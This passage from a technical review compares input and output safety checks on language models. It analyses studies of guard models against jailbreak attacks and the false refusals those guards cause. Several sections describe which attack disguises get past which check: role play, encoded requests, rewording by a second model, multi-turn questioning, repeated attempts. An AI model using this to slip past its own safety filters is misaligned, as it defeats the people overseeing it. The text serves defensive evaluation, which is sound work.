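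Errors in public test sets have a similar effect. The HaloGuard developers reviewed 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their guard made on replies. They judged 66.6% to be real mistakes by the guard and attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the test sets and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors in more than one group. They used their own policy to decide, which may have favored their guard. Even so, differences of one or two points between guards probably mean little.

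### One guard in both positions

A better comparison uses the same guard in both positions, with the same target model, and counts what reaches the user. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* did this in 2024 with Llama Guard 3 and the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters). Both models are old now, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

The researchers used adversarial prompts to measure violations and borderline prompts to measure false refusals, with more than 4,000 prompts in total for each language. They ran the model with Llama Guard 3 checking only inputs, only outputs, or both. The table gives changes relative to the unguarded model.

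| Language | Violations: input check | Output check | Both | False refusals: input check | Output check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −76% | −75% | −86% | +95% | +25% | +102% |
| French | −38% | −45% | −59% | +27% | +4% | +29% |
| German | −57% | −60% | −77% | +32% | +14% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | −54% | −71% | +60% | +14% | +62% |
| Italian | −34% | −34% | −48% | +27% | +5% | +29% |
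| Portuguese | −51% | −57% | −65% | +35% | +13% | +39% |
| Spanish | −41% | −50% | −60% | +26% | +10% | +27% |
| Thai | −43% | −39% | −51% | +37% | +8% | +39% |

The two checks prevented similar shares of violations in most languages. The output check did better in French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, the input check did better in Thai and very slightly in English, and they tied in Hindi and Italian. They differed much more in false refusals. Outside English, the input check raised false refusals by 26% to 60%, and the output check raised them by 4% to 14%.

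The borderline prompts probably explain much of that difference. These prompts, such as the question about stealing the spotlight from a friend, sound harmful but have safe answers. An input check has to judge the suspicious wording, while an output check can judge the harmless answer. Everyday messages rarely sound so suspicious, so the input check would probably cause fewer false refusals on them.

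Because these are relative changes, they don't show how many violations or false refusals remained. Suppose an unguarded model broke the policy on 50 of 1,000 adversarial prompts and declined 40 of 1,000 borderline ones. The English percentages would then give these results:

| | Violations per 1,000 adversarial prompts | False refusals per 1,000 borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 50 | 40 |
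| Input check | 12 | 78 |
| Output check | 12.5 | 50 |
| Both | 7 | 81 |

For the same reason, the table of languages doesn't show that users were safer in English than in Italian. A smaller percentage reduction can leave fewer violations if the starting rate was lower.

### Differences between categories

The paper also breaks down the English violations by category. The last column below, inferred from the rounded percentages, gives the smallest number of violations by the unguarded model that is consistent with all three percentages.

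| Category | Input check | Output check | Both | Smallest number that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | −53% | −47% | −59% | 17 |
| Defamation | −86% | −100% | −100% | 7 |
| Elections | −100% | −100% | −100% | 1 |
| Hate | −36% | −82% | −91% | 11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Intellectual property | −88% | −100% | −100% | 8 |
| Non-violent crimes | −80% | −80% | −100% | 5 |
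| Privacy | −40% | −60% | −60% | 5 |
| Sex-related crimes | −75% | −75% | −88% | 8 |
| Sexual content | −100% | −100% | −100% | 1 |
| Specialised advice | −70% | −70% | −70% | 10 |
| Suicide and self-harm | −62% | −31% | −62% | 13 |
| Violent crimes | −67% | −53% | −80% | 15 |

Hate and self-harm differ most from the overall result. The output check prevented more than twice as many hate violations as the input check, while the input check prevented twice as many self-harm violations as the output check. The paper doesn't explain why, but a request that looks mild, such as one for a joke about some nationality, may get an abusive reply. With self-harm, the user may state the danger openly, while a harmful reply may sound sympathetic.

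Both gaps may also be due to chance. The true counts could be larger than those in the last column, but if they were much larger, the percentages would be unlikely to fit such small counts in every category. If there were 11 hate violations, the input check caught four and the output check nine, with six caught only at output and one only at input. If each of those seven was equally likely to be caught only at input or only at output, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. If there were 13 self-harm violations, four were caught only at input and none only at output, which is equally weak evidence of a difference.

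According to a footnote, the zeros for indiscriminate weapons appear because the rates of violation and false refusal in this category were too low for the test to measure. They don't mean that the guard failed, or that the model never broke the policy.

### Do the two checks miss the same replies?

In English, the input check left 24% of violations and the output check left 25%. If their misses were independent, using both would leave 0.24 × 0.25, or 6%. Using both actually reduced violations by 86%, leaving 14%, more than twice as many as independence would predict, so the two checks tended to miss the same cases.

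Assuming that the three tests used the same replies, the percentages show what happened to every 100 violations:

| | Measured | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks catch it | 65 | 57 |
| Only the input check catches it | 11 | 19 |
| Only the output check catches it | 10 | 18 |
| Neither catches it | 14 | 6 |

The output check caught 75% of all violations but only 42% (10 of 24) of those the input check missed. The two checks also tended to miss the same violations in the other seven languages. The share that got past both was 6 to 14 percentage points higher than it would be if the checks' misses were independent. The difference was smallest in German and largest in Thai.

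The two checks can be expected to miss some of the same violations, because both used the same model with the same training and much the same policy, and the output check also reads the user's message as context. Some violations may be hard for Llama Guard 3 to recognise whether it is checking the prompt or the reply. If it could never detect about 12% of them, and its misses on the rest were independent, the two checks together would miss the observed 14%. Karne found a similar tendency towards shared misses among different monitors that all judged prompts.

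The two checks' false refusals also overlapped. In English, the input check alone raised false refusals by 95% and the output check alone by 25%. Using both raised them by 102%, less than the 120% expected if the checks had stopped different requests. Adding an output check to an existing input check therefore caused few extra false refusals, while adding an input check to an existing output check caused many more. Either addition removed a little over 40% of the remaining violations.

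### A newer test

In a more recent comparison, from 2026, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on 6,998 prompts, with and without the replies. They also ran WildGuard on the same prompt-reply pairs, and scored both guards against whether the reply was harmful. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Guard and text | Harmful replies caught, of about 249 | Pairs with harmless replies flagged, of about 6,750 | AUPRC |
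|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompt only | 182 | about 3,300 | 0.037 |
| Llama Guard 3, prompt and reply | 111 | about 530 | 0.252 |
| WildGuard, prompt only | 209 | about 3,300 | 0.041 |
| WildGuard, prompt and reply | 183 | about 180 | 0.615 |

As in Meta's results, giving the guards the reply reduced false alarms, by about 95% for WildGuard and about 84% for Llama Guard 3. The results agree less well with Meta's on detection, because both guards caught more harmful replies from the prompt alone, Llama Guard 3 by a large margin. But they did so by flagging about half of all the pairs. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.036, so the guards' prompt scores were almost useless for ranking which replies would be harmful.

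This test is harder on input checks than Meta's, because a flag on a malicious prompt counts as unnecessary if the target model handled the prompt safely. Meta measured false refusals only on prompts with safe, helpful answers. Mishra and colleagues also used different target models, seven with between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

How much a guard gains from seeing the reply depends on its training. Prompt Guard 2, which Meta built to find attacks in prompts, had an AUPRC of 0.302 with the prompt alone and 0.357 with the reply added. After Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned each guard on prompts and full replies from their own dataset, WildGuard's AUPRC rose to 0.685 with the reply and 0.379 without it. Llama Guard 3 reached 0.885 with the reply, the best result in the study, but only 0.052 without it. The researchers didn't train a version on prompts alone, which might have done better as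 an input check.

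## Which check catches more jailbreak attempts?

Input checks usually flag a larger share of jailbreak attempts than output checks, but much of the difference comes from attempts the target model would have refused anyway. Among attacks that work, the two checks' detection rates are much closer, and which check catches more depends on how the attacker disguises the request.

### Output detection follows attack success

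Xin and colleagues tested ten published attack methods on seven target models, though not every method on every model. They drew 417 harmful requests from five public collections and removed near-duplicates. Six filters scored the prompts, and five of them also scored the replies. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had succeeded.

Both detection rates are shares of all 417 requests, including those where the attack failed. The table shows how this affects Llama Guard's results for one attack method, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request.

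| Target model | Attacks that succeeded | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 67% | 11% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 75% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 38% | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56% | 62% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 77% | 61% |
| Vicuna-7B | 73% | 82% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% |

The guard was the same in every row. Its output rate rose mainly because the weaker target models produced more harmful replies for it to catch. The Llama-2-7B row alone suggests that input checks are far better, but the Vicuna-7B row shows almost no difference. The input rates also vary, partly because this method writes new prompts for each target.

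Low attack success is only part of the explanation. On Llama-2-7B, a perfect output check would have flagged about 25% of the replies. Llama Guard flagged 6%, so it missed at least roughly three quarters of the successful attacks. Xin and colleagues suggest that when attacks on the two Llama models succeed, the prompts and replies are harder to recognise as harmful.

On Vicuna-7B, the guard flagged more replies (79%) than the judge counted as successful attacks (73%). Some of the flagged replies may have contained harmful material without giving the attacker much help.

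The published tables also contain errors. For the same attack on GPT-4 Turbo, they list OpenAI's moderation service as flagging 57% of prompts and 50% of attempts as passing both checks, a total of more than 100%. Patterns that hold across several models are therefore more reliable evidence than any single figure.

### When nearly every attack works

Xin and colleagues also report detection rates for successful attacks alone, with Mistral-7B as the target. Four of the attack methods succeeded on at least 94% of requests, so their detection rates over all attempts are within a few percentage points of the rates for successful attacks.

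The rewriting method, for example, succeeded on 94% of requests, and Llama Guard flagged 87% of the method's prompts. Only 6% of the prompts failed, so between 81% and 87% of all prompts were flagged and also succeeded. The input check therefore caught between 86% and 93% of the successful attacks. The next table shows the same calculation for all four methods.

| Attack type | Attacks that succeeded | Successful attacks caught by input check | Caught by output check |
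|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by a second model, first method | 94% | 86–93% | 74–81% |
| Rewriting by a second model, second method | 98% | 87–89% | 68–70% |
| Automated search for wording, first method | 98% | 66–68% | 81–83% |
| Automated search for wording, second method | 99% | 100% | 99–100% |

These figures compare the two positions more fairly because refusals hardly affect them. The input check did better on both rewriting methods, the output check did better on one search method, and the two checks were nearly level on the other search method. The large gap on Llama-2-7B is therefore weak evidence of which check is better at recognising attacks that work.

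In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) also singled out successful jailbreaks. They used an automated judge to find the ones that drew unsafe content from ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with weak safety training. Used as input checks, Llama Guard 4 caught 59.2% of these jailbreaks and OpenAI's moderation service caught 43.8%. AutoDefense, a group of language-model agents that judge only replies, caught 47.3%.

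Those three systems differ in much more than position, so we can't tell from the figures which position is better. The figures do show that either kind of check can realistically catch half of successful jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues report the catch rate of Llama Guard 4's output check only for jailbreaks that its input check had missed. Those are harder to catch, so the rate can't be compared with the 59.2%.

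### High detection can come from flagging everything

Detection rates also vary widely between filters. The next table compares the six filters that Xin and colleagues tested. The attacks used the second rewriting method against Mistral-7B, and 98% of them succeeded, so the input and output detection rates have nearly the same denominator. The last column shows the false positive rate on the study's topic-matched harmless prompts.

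| Filter | Jailbreak prompts flagged | Replies flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 71% | 34% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 87% | 69% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 99% | 20% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 27% | 33% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 89% | – | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 99% | 95% | 14% |

Prompt Guard flags everything, so its 99% means little. This also explains its near-perfect input detection elsewhere in the study. With Prompt Guard in the group, at least one filter would flag almost any prompt, which weakens Xin and colleagues' conclusion that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack.

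The general reasoning model o3, which the researchers used as a judge, provides better evidence that detection is possible. It caught nearly all of these attacks in both positions. It also flagged about one in seven harmless prompts, though these were meant to be hard to tell apart from harmful ones. For example, one asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved over recent decades, and its harmful counterpart asked how to make a bomb.

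Llama Guard flagged 96% of the same harmful requests when they had no jailbreak wording. The rewriting lowered that to 87%, and the first search method to 67%. Jailbreak wording can weaken an input check considerably, but it can also make a request easier to spot, as the second search method did. The study has no comparable false positive rates for replies, so it can't show whether input or output checks offer the better trade-off between catching attempts and avoiding false positives.

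### Three cloud platforms

Commercial filters raise the same problem of what to count. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters on three cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own guardrails and so has a commercial interest in finding gaps in other companies' products. The team finished testing before March 10, 2025, and the platforms may have changed since.

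All three platforms ran the same target model, with every filter at its strictest setting. The team used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from a public benchmark, choosing jailbreaks that human reviewers had judged successful in earlier tests. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts.

| Input filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
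|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | 65, or 52.8% (44–61%) | 112, or 91.1% (85–95%) | 114, or 92.7% (87–96%) |
| Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | 1, or 0.1% (0.02–0.6%) | 6, or 0.6% (0.3–1.3%) | 131, or 13.1% (11–15%) |

Platforms 2 and 3 blocked about the same share of jailbreaks, but Platform 3 also blocked 131 harmless prompts, more than 20 times as many as Platform 2. Of those 131 prompts, 95 were maths questions and 25 were requests to review code.

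For Platform 1, Unit 42 lists 65 jailbreaks as blocked and 51 as missed, which leaves seven of the 123 unaccounted for. If the 51 is correct, the filter blocked 72 jailbreaks, or 58.5%, which would still be well behind the other two platforms.

Role play accounted for 59 of the 71 listed jailbreaks that got past the input filters across the three platforms. Nearly all the others were indirect requests, which fits the low recall Karne measured on softly worded requests.

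Unit 42 reports that the output filters on the three platforms blocked 2, 1 and 0 replies to jailbreaks in one table, but 9, 13 and 8 in another. The first table apparently counts only jailbreaks that had passed the input filter. Few did on Platforms 2 and 3, and the target model refused most of the remaining jailbreaks on all three platforms, so the output filters had almost no harmful replies to block.

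For the second table, the team turned the input filters off. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, leaving 14 replies for the output filters to catch. The next table uses those 14 as the denominator.

| Output filter alone | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked, of the 14 not refused | 9, or 64% (39–84%) | 13, or 93% (69–99%) | 8, or 57% (33–79%) |
| Harmful replies that reached the user | 5 | 1 | 6 |

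Platform 3's filter scored 0% or 57%, depending on which cases the researchers counted. With only 14 cases, the confidence intervals are very wide and overlap, so there isn't enough data to rank the three output filters reliably.

The number of harmful replies that got through each check gives a fairer comparison. On Platform 1, five harmful replies reached the user with only the input filters on, and five with only the output filters on. The checks were almost equal on Platform 2, where the counts were 0 and 1, but the input check did better on Platform 3, where they were 0 and 6.

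Assuming the same 14 jailbreaks would have worked each time, Platform 3's input filter stopped six that its output filter missed, and the output filter stopped none that the input filter missed. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so it is reasonable evidence that the input filter catches more jailbreaks on that platform. But that input filter also blocked 13% of harmless prompts.

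The output filters raised very few false alarms. In the main results, Platform 2 wrongly blocked two harmless replies in 1,000 and the other platforms blocked none. According to a later passage, Platform 2 blocked only one reply, which was in fact harmful. Either way, the rate was far below Platform 3's 13.1% false-alarm rate for inputs.

### One guard in both positions

A commercial platform may use different filters for prompts and replies. In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used the same three guards to check both prompts and replies, protecting Llama-3-8B against nine attack methods. GPT-4o scored the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if its reply got the highest harm score.

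The review measures how often attacks get past the guard, but it calculates this rate differently for input and output checks. For an input check, the rate is the share of jailbreak prompts that the guard allows. For an output check, it is the share of all attempts that end with a harmful reply the guard misses. An attempt that the target model refuses therefore makes the output check look more effective.

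Under this rule, 70.4% of attacks got past Llama Guard when it checked prompts and only 22.5% when it checked replies. But the share of attacks that ended in harm was almost the same, at 22.7% with the input check and 22.5% with the output check. With no guard, it was 23.7%, so Llama Guard prevented very little harm in either position.

When the model refuses a jailbreak attempt, Xin and colleagues count it as a failure for the output check because the check flagged nothing, while Wang, Ji and colleagues count it as a success because no harmful reply got through. This difference alone can make the output check look much worse than the input check in the first study and much better in the second.

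Attack success rate doesn't have this problem because it means the same thing in both positions. One of the nine methods, an adaptive attack spread over several turns, beat all three guards at least 91% of the time in both positions. The table shows the average success rate of the other eight.

| Guard | Attacks that succeed with input check | With output check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 15.2% |
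| Llama Guard | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| WildGuard | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 3.7% | 4.0% |

The choice of guard affected attack success far more than whether the guard checked inputs or outputs. Replacing Llama Guard with WildGuard cut attack success by more than half in either position, while moving a guard between positions changed it by less than two percentage points. Some attacks adapted to the system they targeted, so the guards weren't always tested on identical prompts.

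False positive rates differed more between input and output checks. The researchers tested each guardrail on 1,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, then scored it from 0, for the highest false positive rate in the test (22.1%), to 1, for the lowest. WildGuard scored 0.46 as an input check and 0.91 as an output check. If the lowest rate was close to zero, those scores correspond to false positive rates of about 12% and 2%. Llama Guard and GuardReasoner also scored better as output checks.

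The input check had a clearer lead in a more recent test. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested WildGuard as an input check and as an output check against five attack methods, with Vicuna and GPT-3.5 as the target models. Checking prompts reduced attack success by an average of 79.9%, compared with 70.8% for checking replies.

The input check also harmed ordinary use more. Luo and Han had a language model compare the guarded systems' answers to normal instructions with those of a reference model. WildGuard lowered the systems' win rate by 9.6% when it checked prompts and by 6.8% when it checked replies. They measured this on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

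Vicuna and GPT-3.5 resist jailbreaks poorly, which makes a guard's effect easier to measure. But the 79.9% and 70.8% figures may not hold for a model that refuses most of these attacks by itself. In pilot runs on the most advanced commercial models, the attacks almost never succeeded, so a guard had little to prevent.

### How the attacker disguises the request

The results differ consistently between types of attack, which averages don't show. The output check does better on encoded requests, which may contain no recognisably harmful words. With Mistral-7B as the target, Xin and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged 43% of encoded prompts and 74% of the replies. With GPT-4o, it flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the replies.

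The gap was even larger for OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 10% of the encoded prompts sent to GPT-4o and 59% of the replies. The attack succeeded on 71% of requests, so there were more harmful replies than the output check flagged.

Some guards catch encoded attempts that others miss. Chang and colleagues tested one common text encoding and counted a detection if the guard flagged either the prompt or the reply. Llama Guard 4 detected all the attempts and OpenAI's moderation service detected none. Some guards may flag the encoding itself or be able to decode it.

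*SoK* reports the same contrast with other disguises. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded with each guard in each position.

| Attack type | Attempts | No guard | WildGuard, input | WildGuard, output | GuardReasoner, input | GuardReasoner, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts collected online | 1,000 | 7.8% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Automatically varied templates | 100 | 49% | 0% | 9% | 1% | 5% |
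| Requests split into parts | 100 | 10% | 8% | 6% | 8% | 3% |
| Requests in Bengali | 315 | 4.4% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Gradual questioning over several turns | 600 | 22.7% | 15.0% | 14.8% | 14.3% | 10.7% |

Input checks did best against collected prompts and templates, which often repeat recognisable wording. Output checks did slightly better on the other three types, where the prompt reveals less. WildGuard allowed about 80% of the Bengali prompts, and checking them did not measurably reduce harm.

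The results for collected prompts are the most reliable. In 1,000 attempts, 4 succeeded against WildGuard's input check and 20 against its output check. The differences for Bengali requests and split requests are only a few attacks each and could be due to chance.

An operator can use a library of known attacks to catch repeated wording. Chang and colleagues built a system that compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks and with summaries of published attack methods. It caught every attempt that used two well-known templates, but only about 70% to 91% of attempts in which a language model had refined the wording. It flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4.

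An output check can be much more stable than an input check, as an experiment with simulated household robots showed. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a version of Llama Guard 3 either before the robot's planning model, to judge the instruction, or after it, to judge the finished plan. They used five attack methods and 300 unsafe instructions, such as instructions that would start a fire.

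Checking instructions and checking plans gave similar average results. With text alone, the guard missed 40.0% of attacks when it checked instructions and 44.4% when it checked plans. The simulated harm occurred in 20.1% of cases with instruction checks and 21.2% with plan checks, compared with 47.7% without a guard.

But the input check's miss rate ranged from 15% to 67% depending on the attack, and was highest when the attacker reworded the instruction to sound harmless. The output check's miss rate stayed between 41% and 48%. A second guard, EMBGuard, showed the same pattern. A plan to start a fire contains much the same steps however the attacker asked for it, so rewording affects an output check less.

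Here the output check raised more false alarms, the reverse of the usual result. Llama Guard flagged 2.7% of safe instructions but 21.7% of the plans for them. A plan is a list of small physical actions, which may look dangerous when their purpose is unclear. The guard was also probably trained less on robot plans than on written requests. Output checks that raise few false alarms on chat replies may therefore raise more on other kinds of output.

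### When the attacker can try again

Most of these rates describe single attempts, but an attacker can rewrite a failed prompt and send it again. If a check stopped 90% of attempts and its misses were independent, it would stop all ten attempts by an attacker only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Real misses aren't independent, but a small difference in the detection rate per attempt can still matter a great deal.

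Luo and Han allow between 5 and 80 attempts per request, depending on the type of attack, and count the request as jailbroken if any attempt succeeds. This standard is harder for a check to meet than a single attempt, which may be one reason WildGuard let through more attacks in their test.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) compared a fixed set of 300 harmful prompts with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts at each request. Against an unprotected Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 34.0% with the fixed prompts to 74.3% with the automated attacker. With various defences and a second target model, the rise was between 8 and 40 percentage points.

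On Qwen, most of that rise remained when the attacker couldn't see the model's replies and knew only that each attempt had failed. Persistence seems to have mattered more than learning from the replies. Fixed test sets therefore probably overstate how well input and output checks work against a determined attacker.

In the same study, Bayoumi and colleagues describe an early version of their defence that used a classifier as an input check and applied extra protection only to the prompts it flagged as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests (39%) as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

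Part of that concentration comes from the design, because the other 184 requests had extra protection and these had none. The figure shows that when later protection depends on an input check, a request that the check misses doesn't get that protection either. It doesn't prove that the classifier tended to miss the requests that the model would answer, as Karne found with other guards. The researchers dropped the classifier and protected every request.

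### Judging a predicted reply

An input check is fast but lacks the reply, and an output check has to wait for it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, try to avoid both problems by giving the guard a prediction of the reply. The system works in three steps:

1. One or more very small language models, with at most about a billion parameters, write several draft replies to the user's prompt.
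2. A guard reads the prompt together with the drafts.
3. If the guard finds a problem, the system refuses. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to the target model.

For the method to work, jailbreaks that work on a large model must often work on a small one too. The drafts can be poor answers, as long as the guard can use them to identify what the user was asking for.

Checking only the prompt, Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of the prompts that one automated search method had produced for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Across two search methods, the drafts reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks by an average of 32.4% compared with checking only the prompt, and by 17.4% compared with checking the prompt and the target model's actual reply. All three arrangements were 98% accurate on harmless prompts.

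One possible reason drafts could be more useful than the real reply is that the guard sees several of them, and only one has to reveal the harm. The small models may also comply more readily than the target does, in which case some of the extra attacks caught would have failed anyway.

The results also varied widely. The 17.4% improvement had a standard deviation of 44.7 percentage points, so the drafts probably did worse than the real reply in some combinations of attack and model. The gain in speed was clearer, with the system cutting the time from prompt to response by 97% compared with an output check. On harmless prompts, it added 0.59% to that time.

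### When the forbidden text is known

Output checks have the clearest advantage when the operator knows exactly what the model must not reveal, such as a password in its instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a filter that compares each reply with a fixed list of secrets. The filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed.

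An input filter for the same job would have to anticipate every way of asking for the secret, and attackers kept finding new ones. The output filter only had to look for a short list of values, however the attacker had persuaded the model. A simple text match could still miss a secret that the model spells backwards or encodes, unless the filter also looks for those forms. Operators can't list every possible threat, insult or dangerous instruction, so for these they need guards that judge meaning, and such guards sometimes make mistakes.

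## How much is gained by checking both?

A second check usually prevents some harm that the first misses. It also causes extra false refusals, and an operator willing to accept those could often gain as much by lowering the first check's threshold. Guards that read the prompt and reply together look more promising, although there is still little direct evidence for them.

### Ways to combine checks

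The simplest arrangement blocks an exchange if either check flags it. Harm gets through only when both checks miss it, but either check can wrongly stop a harmless exchange.

A tiered arrangement uses the output check only for doubtful prompts. The system blocks prompts that score high on the input check, lets the target model answer those that score low, and reviews the replies to those in between. This takes fewer reviews than checking every reply, and it lets through some alarming questions that have harmless answers. However, if a harmful prompt scores low, the reply isn't reviewed.

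In a cascade, a guard that takes little compute screens all traffic, and a more accurate guard that takes more compute determines how to handle whatever the first one flags. A false alarm by the first guard uses some extra compute but doesn't block anyone, so the operator can set its threshold very low. The threshold needs to be low because the second guard never checks what the first one lets through.

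An exchange classifier is a single guard that scores the prompt and then keeps scoring the reply as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. Operators can combine this design with others, for example by building a cascade of two exchange classifiers.

### How misses and false alarms combine

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for how often an attack gets past two safeguards that judge the same input:

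share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares each safeguard misses on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the share both miss is p₁ × p₂. The same formula gives the share of harmless messages that both safeguards flag. Subtracting this share from the sum of their false positive rates gives the share that at least one of them flags.

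In this invented example, each check misses 30% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Correlation | Harmful exchanges that both miss | Harmless exchanges that either flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 1.0% |

When two checks tend to flag the same cases, adding the second catches less additional harm but also raises fewer additional false alarms. Real checks do overlap in this way, and the English results for Llama Guard 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* imply a correlation of about 0.43 between the violations missed at input and those missed at output.

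If the two checks' errors are uncorrelated, using both checks in the example cuts the miss rate from 30% to 9% but doubles the false positive rate to 2%. A single check would also miss fewer harmful exchanges if its threshold were lowered until it flagged 2% of harmless ones. A fair comparison therefore sets both systems to the same total false positive rate and then compares how many harmful exchanges each one misses.

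Adding a second check can greatly increase refusals of borderline but legitimate requests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a set of cybersecurity tests for language models, includes legitimate requests that sound like requests for help with an attack. Llama 3 alone refused almost none of them. The system refused 2% when Llama Guard 3 checked only outputs and 10% when it checked both inputs and outputs. On harmful requests, the two checks together reduced violations by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

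### When safeguards affect each other

Measuring safeguards separately can give a poor estimate of how they will work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older chat model with weak safety training. They used a guard that checked both prompts and replies, two activation probes, two filters for odd-looking text, a standing instruction that encouraged refusals, and a method that ran several altered copies of each prompt and took a vote.

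The researchers then sent 100 harmless prompts on sensitive topics. The target model alone refused eight. When safeguards were added one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of the seven setups, so the full stack would be expected to refuse about 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no single setup had refused. The researchers attribute this to the two safeguards that change what the target model reads, which together can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

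Ordinary input and output checks leave the prompt unchanged, so they are less likely to interact like this. Even so, an operator should measure false refusals on the complete system, using traffic like its own. In this study, the researchers set one probe to flag 1% of ordinary instructions, but the system with that probe refused 26% of the harmless prompts on sensitive topics.

The stack also helped less than the separate measurements suggested. An automated attacker that could adapt to the safeguards succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no protection and on 3% with the guard alone. It succeeded on 2% with all seven safeguards, but the difference from the guard alone is too small to distinguish from chance. Without the guard, the other six together allowed 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone and 47% predicted from their separate results. The researchers also attacked four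 pairs of these weaker safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member.

These results don't show whether using input and output checks together catches more than using one alone, because the guard checked both and the study counts it as one safeguard. They do show that weak safeguards can add little to a strong one. However, a different type of attack got past the guard 19% of the time, so the strongest safeguard against one type of attack may miss more of another, which other safeguards could then catch.

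A second check adds nothing if the first already stops every attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the output filter for known secrets stopped every attack with or without the other defences. When the researchers removed the filter but kept the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks obtained some secret information, though the leaks were minor.

### A tiered system tested on 970 prompts

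Cognetti and Krishnamachari compared an input check with a tiered system, using Jev as the guard in both. Their 970 prompts consisted of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, most of them blunt, and 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions from XSTest. The target model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has only 1.5 billion parameters.

The input check blocked every prompt with a harm score of at least 0.50. The tiered system blocked prompts that scored at least 0.90 and let the model answer those below 0.30 without review. For prompts that scored in between, Jev reviewed the reply and blocked it if the reply scored at least 0.50.

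| | No guard | Input check | Tiered system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench requests answered, of 520 | 349 (67.1%) | 2 (0.4%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Unsafe XSTest questions answered, of 200 | 178 (89.0%) | 15 (7.5%) | 37 (18.5%) |
| All harmful-labelled prompts answered, of 720 | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |
| Safe questions refused, of 250 | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The tiered system refused fewer safe questions but answered more of the prompts labelled harmful. It reviewed the replies to 79 requests, 8.1% of the total. Only three of those requests came from AdvBench, because Jev gave nearly all AdvBench requests very high scores and blocked them before the model could answer. Testing with blunt requests can therefore show little about how useful an output check is.

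The researchers calculated what would have happened without the reviews. The system would have answered 47 harmful-labelled prompts and refused four safe questions. The reviews blocked seven replies to harmful-labelled prompts and six to safe questions, so the system answered 40 harmful-labelled prompts and refused 10 safe questions.

Without reviews, the tiered system is an input check with a threshold of 0.90, so the same study can be used to compare reviewing replies with lowering that threshold. Lowering it to 0.765 also raised the number of refused safe questions from four to 10, but it reduced the number of harmful-labelled prompts answered from 47 to 33. That is 14 fewer answers, compared with seven fewer from reviewing replies.

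The tiered system did better when the researchers tuned all three of its thresholds together. Both systems in each row below refuse the same share of safe questions:

| Safe questions refused | Harmful-labelled prompts answered, input check | Tiered system | Replies reviewed, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 33 (4.6%) | 28 (3.9%) | 3.0% |
| 10% | 17 (2.4%) | 15 (2.1%) | 0.7% |

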